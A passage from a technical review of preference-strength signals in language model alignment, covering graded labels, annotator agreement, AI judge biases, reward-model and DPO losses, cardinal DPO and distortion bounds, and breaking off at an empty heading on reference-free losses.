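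In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned these scores into binary pairs to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model with DPO. For each prompt, they averaged each response's scores, took the response with the highest average as the chosen one, and picked the rejected response at random from the other three. If the averages are 4.75, 4.5, 3 and 1.25, the gap in the resulting pair is equally likely to be 0.25, 1.75 or 3.5, but the label is the same in each case. They picked at random instead of always rejecting the worst response because this made the data more varied and the training task harder.

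Averaging the scores also loses information. A response that scores 5 on three aspects and 1 on truthfulness averages 4, the same as a response that scores 4 on all four. Preference pairs formed from these averages can therefore fail to reflect a serious falsehood.

In MultiPref, another comparison dataset, four people judge each pair and mark their preference as clear or slight, and the data also includes how long they took. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses stated strength, agreement between annotators and response time as three separate signals for ranking preferences by strength. It treats a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference. However, the recorded time includes writing justifications and answering other questions, so a slow judgement may reflect a long explanation.

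### How far graded labels can be trusted

Agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference was moderate before filtering. Wang and colleagues measured it with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighting penalises a disagreement between −3 and 3 much more than one between −1 and 1. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgements. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three most similar judgements and dropped widely spread ones, and to 0.878 after they removed pairs with an average near zero. Because these steps remove disagreement, the raw figure is the better guide to how well two people agree about strength.

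The same caution applies to the larger successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same scale and a similar filter. Its 40,476 samples have a kappa of 0.890. Khorasani and colleagues used this dataset to test whether strong labels are more reproducible. They set aside one annotator's judgement, kept the cases where the others agreed on the direction, and checked whether the missing judgement matched. It matched 96.35% of the time when the others' preference was weak, and 100% when it was moderate or strong.

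The filter guaranteed the 100%, because judgements of 2 and −1 are three points apart and a pair with both among its three retained judgements would already have been dropped. Only a pair with two weak judgements one way and one weak judgement the other way could survive with a disagreement in direction. Khorasani and colleagues conclude only that strength labels are relevant. They say their audit does not show that the grades are evenly spaced or that they work as measures of confidence.

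*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, includes a test that avoids this problem. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time (34 of 46) when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". Strong preferences recurred more often, as one would expect, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be chance. The test also counted only whether people favoured the same response, not whether they gave the same grade.

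Llama 2 offers indirect evidence from far more data. Meta's safety reward model matched the annotators' choice on 94.3% of the safety test pairs marked "significantly better", 76.3% of those marked "better", 65.7% of those marked "slightly better" and 55.3% of those given the lowest grade. Meta also found that annotators agreed with each other more often on pairs with larger differences. Strong grades therefore tend to mark choices that are easier to predict. They may also mark large differences in value, but a choice can be easy to predict even when that difference is small, as when two responses are identical except for a spelling mistake in one.

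Raters use the same scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which concerns judgements of aesthetic quality, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One rater gave the extreme scores, 1 and 5, 10% of the time, and another gave them 81% of the time. A four-point gap between two scores is therefore much more unusual from the first rater than from the second. Pairwise judgements produced more similar rankings across raters, with less variation in each rater's distance from the consensus. But some raters never declared a tie, while others did so for up to a quarter of pairs.

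Groups of raters can differ too. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labels for general, science and coding tasks cluster near −2 and 2, while those for multilingual tasks cluster near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that one annotation company may have trained its workers to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced smaller differences. Neither explanation fits all the data by itself. The company behind the firm labels also supplied HelpSteer2-Preference, where labels cluster near 0, and the coding prompts, whose labels are firm, came from the same source as the multilingual ones. A method that treats a label of 2 as the same strength of preference everywhere would give the general tasks more influence than the multilingual ones, even if the preferences were no stronger.

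In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated each response for helpfulness before comparing the two, so their preference grades can also be compared with their scores. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the preference label at 0.90, and 93.4% of strong preferences were for pairs whose scores differed by three or four points. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so score differences miss many distinctions that people notice. The high correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 1 is likely to grade the pair to match.

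### AI judges

AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time on average, while pairs of students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. Random choices would have agreed 33% of the time. The study measured agreement on which response was better, not whether a two-point gap in GPT-4's scores is twice as important as a one-point gap.

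Changing the scale is a more direct test of whether an AI judge's score is a stable estimate of quality. If it is, scores given on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 should match after rescaling. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models. The scores matched well on tasks with fairly objective criteria, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but much less well on open-ended chat and summarisation, which are closer to what preference training covers. Across all tasks, the models agreed best with a panel of 12 people on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale.

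Scores can also be affected by things unrelated to the response. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that scores shift when researchers change the order of the scoring criteria, the score labels, or the score attached to a reference answer. According to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), several studies have found that AI judges avoid the ends of a scale. This is particularly damaging for preference strength because it shrinks the score gap most when one answer is excellent and the other terrible.

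AI judges also tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and their own output. The bias towards their own output matters for UltraFeedback because GPT-4 judged the responses and was also one of the 17 models that wrote them. Such biases can make the gap between two scores too large or too small even when the ranking is right. A method that trains on the scores would learn this error, but one that trains on binary labels would not, because the labels record only the order.

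### Tests of strength in reward models

Reward models give the cleanest tests of whether noisy grades still help, because researchers can keep the data fixed and change only the loss. With m for the grade (1, 2 or 3) and Δ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, Wang and colleagues compared three losses on HelpSteer2-Preference:

- regular: −log σ(Δ), which ignores the grade;
- margin: −log σ(Δ − m), which Meta introduced for Llama 2 and which asks for a larger score gap when the grade is higher;
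- scaled: −m · log σ(Δ), which has the same effect as repeating a pair m times.

The last two use the grade differently. When both responses have the same score, the scaled loss pushes three times as hard on a "much better" pair as on a "slightly better" one. The margin loss pushes only 1.3 times as hard, but it keeps pushing strongly on the "much better" pair after the scores begin to separate.

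The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers. The figures are the percentage of comparisons in which a model scored the right response higher.

| Loss | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall, when first trained on helpfulness scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 |
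| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss scored highest overall. Without the earlier training on helpfulness scores, it beat both other losses by 1.2 points, and both losses that used the grade did better on safety and worse on reasoning than the regular loss. With that training, the scaled loss beat the margin loss by 0.7 points and the regular loss by 1.0. A model trained on the helpfulness scores alone reached 93.0, and only the scaled loss improved on that. RewardBench checks only which response scores higher, so these results don't show whether any of the losses produced score gaps of the right size.

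Meta's own test of the margin found a similarly modest benefit. On helpfulness comparisons, average accuracy was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with margins of up to 1 and 62.9% with margins of up to 3. The larger margins raised accuracy most on pairs marked "significantly better", from 79.1% to 80.7%, and slightly lowered it on pairs with the lowest grade. They also pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes. Meta warned that this could affect reinforcement learning, which is sensitive to the distribution of rewards.

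Afsharrad and colleagues compared ordinal regression with the margin and scaled losses, and with a third approach that converts each grade into a choice probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest. They object that developers set all these numbers by hand. Their learned boundaries matched or beat the alternatives across chat, reasoning and safety tasks. The reward models predicted the grade of unseen pairs to within one step about 85% of the time. That is a lenient standard for a scale with three grades on each side, because a model that picked the right response and always predicted the middle grade, "better", would never be more than one step out.

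## Whether binary labels can reveal strength

Many binary labels together might reveal how much better one response is than another, although a single label can't. If judges almost always reject a dangerous answer but reject a clumsy one only a little more than half the time, those frequencies contain information about strength, and DPO could learn it without grades or scores. Whitfill and Slocum dispute this, and prove that no method trained only on binary comparisons can always find the model its developer would prefer. The two arguments are compatible because they assume different things about how judges choose. Which one matters more in practice depends on how real judges behave and how often they compare similar responses.

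### How choice frequencies reveal reward gaps

Suppose many judges compare the same two responses, and a share p of them prefer the first. The pair then appears in the dataset many times, with some of the labels reversed. If m is the policy's implicit margin in favour of the first response, the average DPO loss on the pair is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

This is the population form of the loss in the work of Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) equals p, which happens at

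m = log (p / (1 − p)).

Labels for the first response push the margin up and labels against it push the margin down. The two balance when the sigmoid of the margin equals p, the share of labels that favour the first response. If judges choose as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, p is also the sigmoid of the reward gap, so the margin settles at the gap itself. In the drug-dose example, 599 votes out of 1,000 for the better wording in pair B give a margin of 0.4, and 982 votes out of 1,000 for the safe dose in pair A give a margin of 4. DPO then recovers a tenfold difference in strength, even though each label records only which response a judge preferred.

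Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general version for reward models. They show that the Bradley-Terry loss on a whole dataset equals a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences, one for each pair. Each divergence measures how far the choice probability implied by the fitted rewards is from the true one, and pairs that appear more often get more weight. Minimising the loss therefore means matching the choice frequencies as closely as possible. If some set of rewards matches them exactly and the model can represent it, unlimited data will recover the correct probability for every pair the data covers. The same reasoning applies to DPO, which uses its implicit reward in the same formula.

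### Pairs that judges compare only once

Real datasets rarely contain a thousand judgements of one pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from anonymous language models. Chatbot Arena had about 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for every response.

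A network must then learn strength from patterns across many similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that this can work under certain assumptions, with the network's predicted choice probabilities approaching the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The main assumption is that reward varies smoothly with the numerical representation of the text that the network receives. Dosage errors are a hard case for this assumption, because a wrong unit barely changes the text but can greatly change the reward.

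Binary labels can reveal some information about preference strength. *ResponseRank* ran simulations with known true rewards, in which a standard Bradley-Terry model learned reward gaps whose sizes correlated with the true ones. But a model that also received simulated response times matched the Bradley-Terry model's results with 61–83% of the data.

The same researchers then ranked the pairs in MultiPref by how much each pair's four annotators agreed. Training on that ranking as well as the preferences raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark, by 3.0 points over standard training. Annotators' own statements of strength added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Agreement among four people is a rough measure of how often people choose one response over the other, so the gain suggests that standard training had missed some of the information about strength in those frequencies.

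Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether reward models learn how much annotators disagree in *Diverging Preferences*. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label. If label frequencies reveal preference strength, a model should predict a small gap between the two responses' rewards when annotators disagree. But the predicted gaps were similar whether annotators agreed or disagreed, even in models trained on every label.

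A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its favoured response an average probability of 79% on pairs with a clear consensus, and 66% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Training on every annotator's label lowered these figures to 67% and 58%. This made the model less confident overall, but did not help it distinguish ties from clear preferences.

### The same noise on every prompt

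Choice frequencies depend only on the ratio of the reward gap to the noise in judgements, so recovering the gap also requires equal noise on every prompt. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that the difference between a judge's errors on the two responses comes from the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. Real judges probably violate this assumption, as the spelling slip and the hard-to-check drug dose illustrate.

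Ordinary preference data offers little way to test the assumption across prompts. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), comparisons determine relative scores only among items connected by a chain of comparisons. Judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain connects responses to different prompts. The comparisons therefore don't show that a score gap of 1 on a medical prompt represents as much value as a gap of 1 on a request for a poem.

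Noise can also vary among comparisons for one prompt. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies judges whose attention differs from pair to pair, and gives an exact test of whether any set of rewards can explain their choices. The logarithms of the odds must add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. If the log-odds are 1 for answer A over answer B and 1 for B over C, they must be 2 for A over C, so 88% of judges prefer A. But if judges give the comparison of A with C only half as much attention, perhaps because both answers are long, the log-odds fall to 1 and the share to 73%, and no set of rewards fits all three results.

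A Bradley-Terry model trained on such data fits a compromise, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that this compromise can reverse the ranking judges would give after full consideration. The rewards can also be wrong when the judges' choices pass the loop test. If judges favour concise answers out of habit, their choices can still pass, because the habit has exactly the same effect as extra reward for those answers.

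Pukdee and colleagues used 16 artificial items to measure how much error a wrong model of choice causes. When the model was correct, the average error in predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. When they changed the probabilities so that no set of rewards could produce them, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points. More labels reduce sampling error, but they can't remove the error from assuming the wrong kind of noise.

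### Gaps small enough for judges to disagree

Label frequencies reveal the size of a gap only if some judges pick the worse answer. There is an 83% chance that all ten labels on pair A favour the safe dose, in which case the fitted margin has no finite value because every label pushes it the same way. Ten labels on pair B almost always include some disagreement, but the standard error of the fitted margin is about 0.65, which is larger than the true gap of 0.4.

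Very large gaps are also hard to tell apart. Among 1,000 judges, a gap of 4 produces about 18 votes for the worse answer, while a gap of 8 produces fewer than one. Careless judges make such gaps even harder to distinguish. The last column of the table below gives the margin that an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would reach with unlimited labels if judges answered at random 10% of the time.

| True reward gap | Share choosing the better answer | Chance that ten labels all agree | Fitted margin if judges answer at random 10% of the time |
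|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 59.9% | 0.6% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 83% | 2.65 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 2.94 |

With these judges, doubling the gap from 4 to 8 raises the fitted margin by only 0.29. Binary labels are therefore least informative about the largest differences, which include the most dangerous errors.

Having more judges helps but doesn't always solve the problem. CoVal, an OpenAI dataset, contains four responses to each prompt and rankings from about 17 people on average. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) found enough disagreement to give every response a finite Bradley-Terry score in 1,320 of the dataset's 1,399 sets of rankings, but not in the other 79.

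### The proof that order is not enough

Whitfill and Slocum start from the developer's preferences among whole models and derive preferences among responses from them. One response to a prompt is better than another if substituting it would improve every model. A training method receives comparisons between responses and must choose from a set of feasible models, those that the network can represent and that stay close enough to the pretrained model. They prove that no method can choose the best feasible model for every such set and every developer, however many comparisons it receives.

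The proof uses two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives a safe drug dose but writes a clumsy cover letter, while model 2 gives a dangerous dose but writes a good letter. One developer prefers model 1 because they care more about the dose, and another prefers model 2 because they care more about the letter. Both prefer the safe dose to the dangerous one and the good letter to the clumsy one, so they label every comparison identically. A method that receives identical data must choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

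The result applies to DPO, RLHF and the offset method of Amini and colleagues, because a reward model trained on these comparisons can't add information that the comparisons lack.

What the comparisons lack is the relative weight of each prompt. Under standard axioms of decision theory, a developer's preferences among models correspond to a reward function r(x, y), and the best model has the highest total expected reward across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions represent the same preferences exactly when

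r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The constant b may differ between prompts, but the multiplier a must be the same for all of them. Multiplying the rewards on the dosage prompt alone by 100 would leave every binary comparison unchanged but could reverse the choice between the two models.

The theorem assumes that labels always follow the true order, so it doesn't refute the argument from frequencies. If judges instead made Bradley-Terry errors with the same noise on every prompt, the developer who cared more about the dose would produce more consistent labels on the dosage prompt, and a method could detect the difference. Whitfill and Slocum reply that an obvious spelling error also produces consistent labels, and that most datasets contain only one judgement per pair. The case against recovering strength therefore depends on these two claims about real data as much as on the proof.

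The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often a method picks the wrong model. It matters only when no feasible model gives the best answer to every prompt. If one did, the order of responses would be enough to identify it. Sun and colleagues argue in favour of ordinal data that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since its purpose is to identify good ones. This is true for a system that generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, but not for the RLHF objective, in which the size of each reward gap determines how far the policy moves.

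### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured preference strength directly. Their labellers ranked two responses and stated the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse. Five undergraduates and freelancers gave more than 25,000 of these judgements on pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dialogue data. For part of the dataset, the labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The researchers divided each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, so that a labeller who named large sums throughout would not dominate. Labellers reported that stating an amount made each judgement take roughly 6–10% longer.

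In a pair with a high value, 6.34, one response listed common data structures and the other was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a value of 0.13, both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

To train on these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the DPO loss with a squared error, which they call cardinal DPO. For a pair with implicit margin m and stated value w, the loss is

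(m − w)².

The loss is lowest when the margin equals the stated value w, so a single label sets a finite target, and the loss pulls the margin back down if it rises above that target. At the start of training, when every margin is 0, the gradient on a pair's margin is proportional to w. A pair worth 4 gets ten times the gradient of a pair worth 0.4, while DPO gives both the same gradient. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a version of RLHF trained on such labels always finds the best feasible model if the labels cover every prompt and pair of responses. The proof assumes that the stated amounts are accurate and that an extra dollar always has the same value to a labeller.

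Whitfill and Slocum then checked whether the stated amounts were more than noise. On held-out pairs, the mean squared difference between the model's margins and the stated amounts was 55.92% lower for cardinal DPO than for ordinary DPO. The comparison favours cardinal DPO, which was trained on this measure, but the improvement on unseen pairs shows that the amounts were partly predictable. They also argue, less convincingly, that the Bradley-Terry model implies a logistic distribution of strengths, whereas the stated amounts had a sharper peak and thinner tails. But the model describes how judgements of one pair vary and does not restrict how true gaps vary from pair to pair.

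### Three experiments with cardinal labels

Whitfill and Slocum compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could judge directly between them. They trained a single number that set the weight of each model in a mixture of the two. Labellers compared the responses, stated what each improvement was worth, and then said which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO gave more weight to a labeller's preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for DPO.

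Cardinal DPO and DPO disagreed in 48 cases. Cardinal DPO was right in 91.67% of these and DPO in 33.33%. The figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when a labeller had no preference between the models. Without those ties, cardinal DPO was right in 32 cases and DPO in 4.

The methods differ because, when each model gives one fixed answer to each prompt, DPO favours the model that wins more prompts, while cardinal DPO favours the one whose wins have the higher total value. Suppose model 1 avoids a dangerous dose, worth 4, and model 2 has better wording on two other prompts, worth 0.4 each. DPO picks model 2 by two wins to one, and cardinal DPO picks model 1 by 4 to 0.8. DPO's 83.29% shows that counting wins is usually good enough. The test may also favour cardinal DPO, since a labeller who has just priced each improvement can choose a model by adding up the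 prices.

Another experiment used artificial preferences at a realistic scale. A reward model fine-tuned on the willingness-to-pay data scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. Cardinal DPO received the difference between the two scores, and DPO received only its sign. Both methods trained the same 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over the data, and the researchers measured the average reward of its answers to 1,000 new prompts. Cardinal DPO's improvement over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's. It did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000, and its advantage was greatest on pairs with large score differences. The same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results, so the labels contained no error. The experiment therefore shows how much accurate strengths can help, but it does not test how much human estimates help.

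The final experiment trained the same model on the human amounts. Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how important the difference in each held-out pair was and classed it as one of substance or style. Arena-Hard is a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
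| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Both methods favoured the preferred response about equally often, but on different pairs. Cardinal DPO did better where the stakes were higher, and DPO did better on style. The theory predicts this pattern for a model that can't improve everywhere. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods differed by no more than 0.4 points.

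The absolute scores are low. About 51% is barely better than chance, and both models lost to GPT-4 more than nine times in ten, so the 55% relative gain on Arena-Hard amounts to 2.1 percentage points. The results also changed sharply with β. At β = 0.01, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred response 65.0% of the time and DPO 50.0%. At β = 0.25, both fell to 34.0%, although cardinal DPO stayed ahead on the weighted measures. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for this experiment.

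The labels have weaknesses too. Only one person valued each training pair, and on a small shared set the labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time. The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics which found that hypothetical and real payments are broadly similar, but their labellers were valuing answers to other people's questions. A labeller who won't be taking the medicine may offer little to avoid an answer that recommends an overdose. The study gives good evidence that people can supply useful information about preference strength at modest cost, but only preliminary evidence that training on it produces a better chatbot.

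### When people want different things

The argument from frequencies assumes that judges share one set of preferences and report it with random error. Zhang and colleagues found that people often disagree for reasons other than error. Annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample the researchers examined by hand, more than 75% of disagreements involved matters such as response length or complexity, or a prompt with more than one reasonable interpretation. As in the assisted-dying example, a nearly even split can therefore reflect either weak preferences or strong ones that conflict.

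In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much this ambiguity can reduce the value users get from a trained policy. They assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and makes Bradley-Terry choices based on those values. They judge a policy by its average value across users. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average that any permitted policy could achieve to the trained policy's average. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users could have got twice as much value on average.

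If one user labelled each pair many times, the frequencies would reveal that user's values up to a constant, and a method could reach a distortion of 1. With one comparison from each of many users, some loss is unavoidable even with unlimited data. Let s be the sharpness of users' choices, so that a user picks the first of two responses with probability σ(s · difference in value). (Gölz and colleagues call this β, but it is unrelated to the β in DPO.) When there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

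(s / 2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

At s = 4, this is about 2.07. An example shows why. Suppose 9.4% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 90.6% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.05. The minority choose A over any alternative 98.2% of the time and the majority choose it 45.0% of the time, so A wins 50% of its comparisons overall. The other answers also tie with one another, so the data gives no reason to choose A. Yet A's average value is 0.094, about twice the 0.045 of any other answer.

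The loss arises because the sigmoid flattens out. The minority's preference is 20 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their votes only about ten times as far from an even split. Noisier choices cause less distortion because the sigmoid is nearly straight around zero. The bound approaches 1 as s approaches 0, and grows in proportion to s when choices become almost certain.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a majority of comparisons, matches this limit exactly. DPO and RLHF, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. Their distortion can grow exponentially with s when the policy must stay near the reference model. Even without that constraint, their distortion for large s is at least about s, roughly twice the limit.

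The exponential result comes from an example in which most comparisons involve a popular answer that the reference model almost never gives. The fitted rewards describe those comparisons well but get the order of two less popular answers wrong. The policy can't move far enough from the reference model to give the popular answer often, so it gives the worse of the other two.

These are worst cases for a single prompt, and typical losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested a method that can give different groups of users different responses. They used people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28 under NLHF and 1.08 under their method. They also prove that distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members nearly all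 share a favourite response, if the policy is allowed to give that response every time. Knowing which group a user belongs to can therefore reduce the loss without measuring how strongly each person feels.

### DPO as a voting rule

Holliday and colleagues study what DPO does with a group's preferences by treating annotators as voters and responses as candidates. They assume that DPO finds its ideal solution for one prompt and a few responses. In that case, the trained policy gives response y a probability proportional to

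π_ref(y | x) · u(y)^(1/β),

where u(y) is e raised to the response's fitted Bradley-Terry reward. If every voter ranks all the responses and the reference model gives them equal probability, the final order is the same as under the Borda count. That voting system gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate. A voter's strong preference between two responses earns the same single point as a slight one.

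DPO has some of the properties people expect of a fair election. If a voter moves a response up in their ranking and nothing else changes, the response's probability never falls. The order of two batches of votes doesn't affect the result, provided that each round of training reaches its ideal solution and the resulting model becomes the reference for the next round.

DPO can violate positive involvement, the condition that adding a voter who ranks a response first should not make that response less likely. The Borda count satisfies this condition. In one example, Holliday and colleagues used CoVal rankings, with β = 0.1 and a reference distribution from the language model Mistral Nemo. Adding a voter who ranked a response first cut that response's probability from 0.87 to 0.27.

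This can happen because the new ballot also changes the rewards fitted to the other responses, and a rival may gain more than the voter's favourite. At β = 0.1, the formula raises each u(y) to the tenth power, which turns a small change in the fitted rewards into a large change in probability. In the example, the reference model had also given one rival almost all the probability, so modest support for that rival outweighed the new first-place vote.

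Such reversals are fairly common where one vote matters. Holliday and colleagues looked at the CoVal prompts on which a single voter could change some response's probability by at least one percentage point. Under DPO with β = 0.1, between 14% and 20% of these prompts showed a reversal of at least that size, depending on the reference model. Most reversals changed a probability by no more than 5 to 10 points. When the researchers trained real models with DPO on these rankings, the models reproduced nearly all of the reversals. The reversals were negligible with a reference model that gave all four responses equal probability.

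## Other offline losses and what each does with a pair

Well-known alternatives to the DPO loss include SLiC-HF, IPO, SimPO, ORPO, DPO-Positive and KTO. They differ in whether they use a reference model and in how strongly they keep separating two responses that the policy already ranks correctly. Some include a margin, the amount by which the chosen response should lead the rejected one. In the standard versions, the developer sets one margin for the whole dataset, so it doesn't reflect how much better the chosen response is in any particular pair.

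### A general form

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat preference learning as a classification problem in which the policy must predict which response the judge preferred. The obvious measure of error is the share of wrong predictions, but gradient training needs a smoother function. They therefore write the loss as

E[f(m)],

where m is the implicit margin and f is a convex function, one that never curves downward. DPO uses f(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), which is another way of writing −log σ(m). The hinge function max(0, 1 − m) gives a version of SLiC-HF, and the squared error (m − 1)² gives IPO. The main condition on f is that it slopes downward at m = 0, so that training starts by raising the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

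The steepness of that slope is how hard a pair pushes on its own margin. A negative number in the table means the loss pushes the margin back down.

| Implicit margin | DPO | Hinge, target 1 | Squared error, target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | −6 |

DPO's gradient shrinks as a pair's margin grows but never reaches zero. The hinge loss has a constant gradient until the margin reaches the target, and zero gradient after that. Squared error pulls the margin towards the target from either side, but its gradient is largest for pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round, which may be mislabelled.

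Tang and colleagues show that these differences matter little at the start of training. While the policy is still close to the reference model, any smooth f behaves like a squared error. One term raises the margin, and another, which grows with the square of the margin, limits how far the policy moves. The losses diverge only on pairs whose margins become large.

Losses without a reference model can take the same form, with another score replacing the implicit reward. The loss is then f(s(y_w) − s(y_l)), where s might be a response's log-probability or its average log-probability per token. Neither s nor f depends on how serious the rejected response's fault is, so if the probabilities are equal, the dangerous dose in pair A and the clumsy wording in pair B produce the same loss, as they do in DPO.

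### Hinge and squared-error losses

SLiC-HF appeared in May 2023, shortly before DPO. Its loss, which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SLiC-HF*, is

max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w | x) + log π_θ(y_l | x)) − λ log π_θ(y_t | x).

The first term of the loss is a hinge on the two log-probabilities, with no reference model. The second is ordinary supervised training on a target text y_t, which keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model it started from. The method therefore needs both preference pairs and a target text for each prompt. The target text can come from the original fine-tuning data or be the best of several samples from the model.

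Zhao and colleagues set the margin δ to a constant 1 in their experiments, so the hinge loss falls to zero once the chosen response is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the rejected one. If the two answers in a pair were the only possible ones, the better answer would then have a probability of 0.73. That might be enough for the wording preference in pair B, but in pair A the policy would still recommend a dangerous dose 27% of the time, unless the supervised term lowered that figure. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* notes that δ could instead depend on a difference in scores.

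IPO, or identity preference optimisation, uses squared error. Azar and colleagues designed it to keep the policy near the reference model even when every label for a pair points the same way. They write τ for β, and their loss on a pair is

(log (π_θ(y_w | x) / π_θ(y_l | x)) − log (π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) − 1/(2τ))².

Multiplying everything inside the outer brackets by τ gives the implicit margin minus 1/2, so IPO aims at an implicit margin of 1/2 for every pair. (The version in the table has a target of 1 because Tang and colleagues' β is twice τ. Apart from a constant factor, the losses are identical.)

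At τ = 0.1, this target calls for the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's to grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, in both pairs. Under the RLHF objective with β = 0.1 and the true reward gaps of 4 and 0.4, the best policy would raise the ratio by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷ in pair A and 55 in pair B. IPO's target is therefore far too low for pair A (the dose) and nearly three times too high for pair B (the wording). Changing τ can't fix this, because both pairs would still have the same target.

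A factor of 148 may still make a dangerous answer rare. If the reference model gives the two doses equal probability, the policy gives the dangerous one less than 1% of the time. But if the reference model is 100 times more likely to give the dangerous dose than the other, a policy that reaches IPO's target still gives the dangerous dose about 40% of the time.

IPO does separate the two pairs when each has many labels. If a share p of judges prefer the first response and the rest prefer the second, the average squared error is lowest at an implicit margin of p − 1/2, which is 0.482 for pair A and 0.099 for pair B. However, these margins differ by a factor of about 5, while the true gaps differ by a factor of 10, and no pair's target can exceed 1/2 however dangerous the rejected answer is. With one label per pair, both targets return to 1/2.

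Whitfill and Slocum's cardinal DPO has the same squared form as IPO, but its target is the amount a labeller would pay for the better response. The shape of IPO's loss therefore suits learning from preference strength, but IPO lacks a measured target.

### Losses without a reference model

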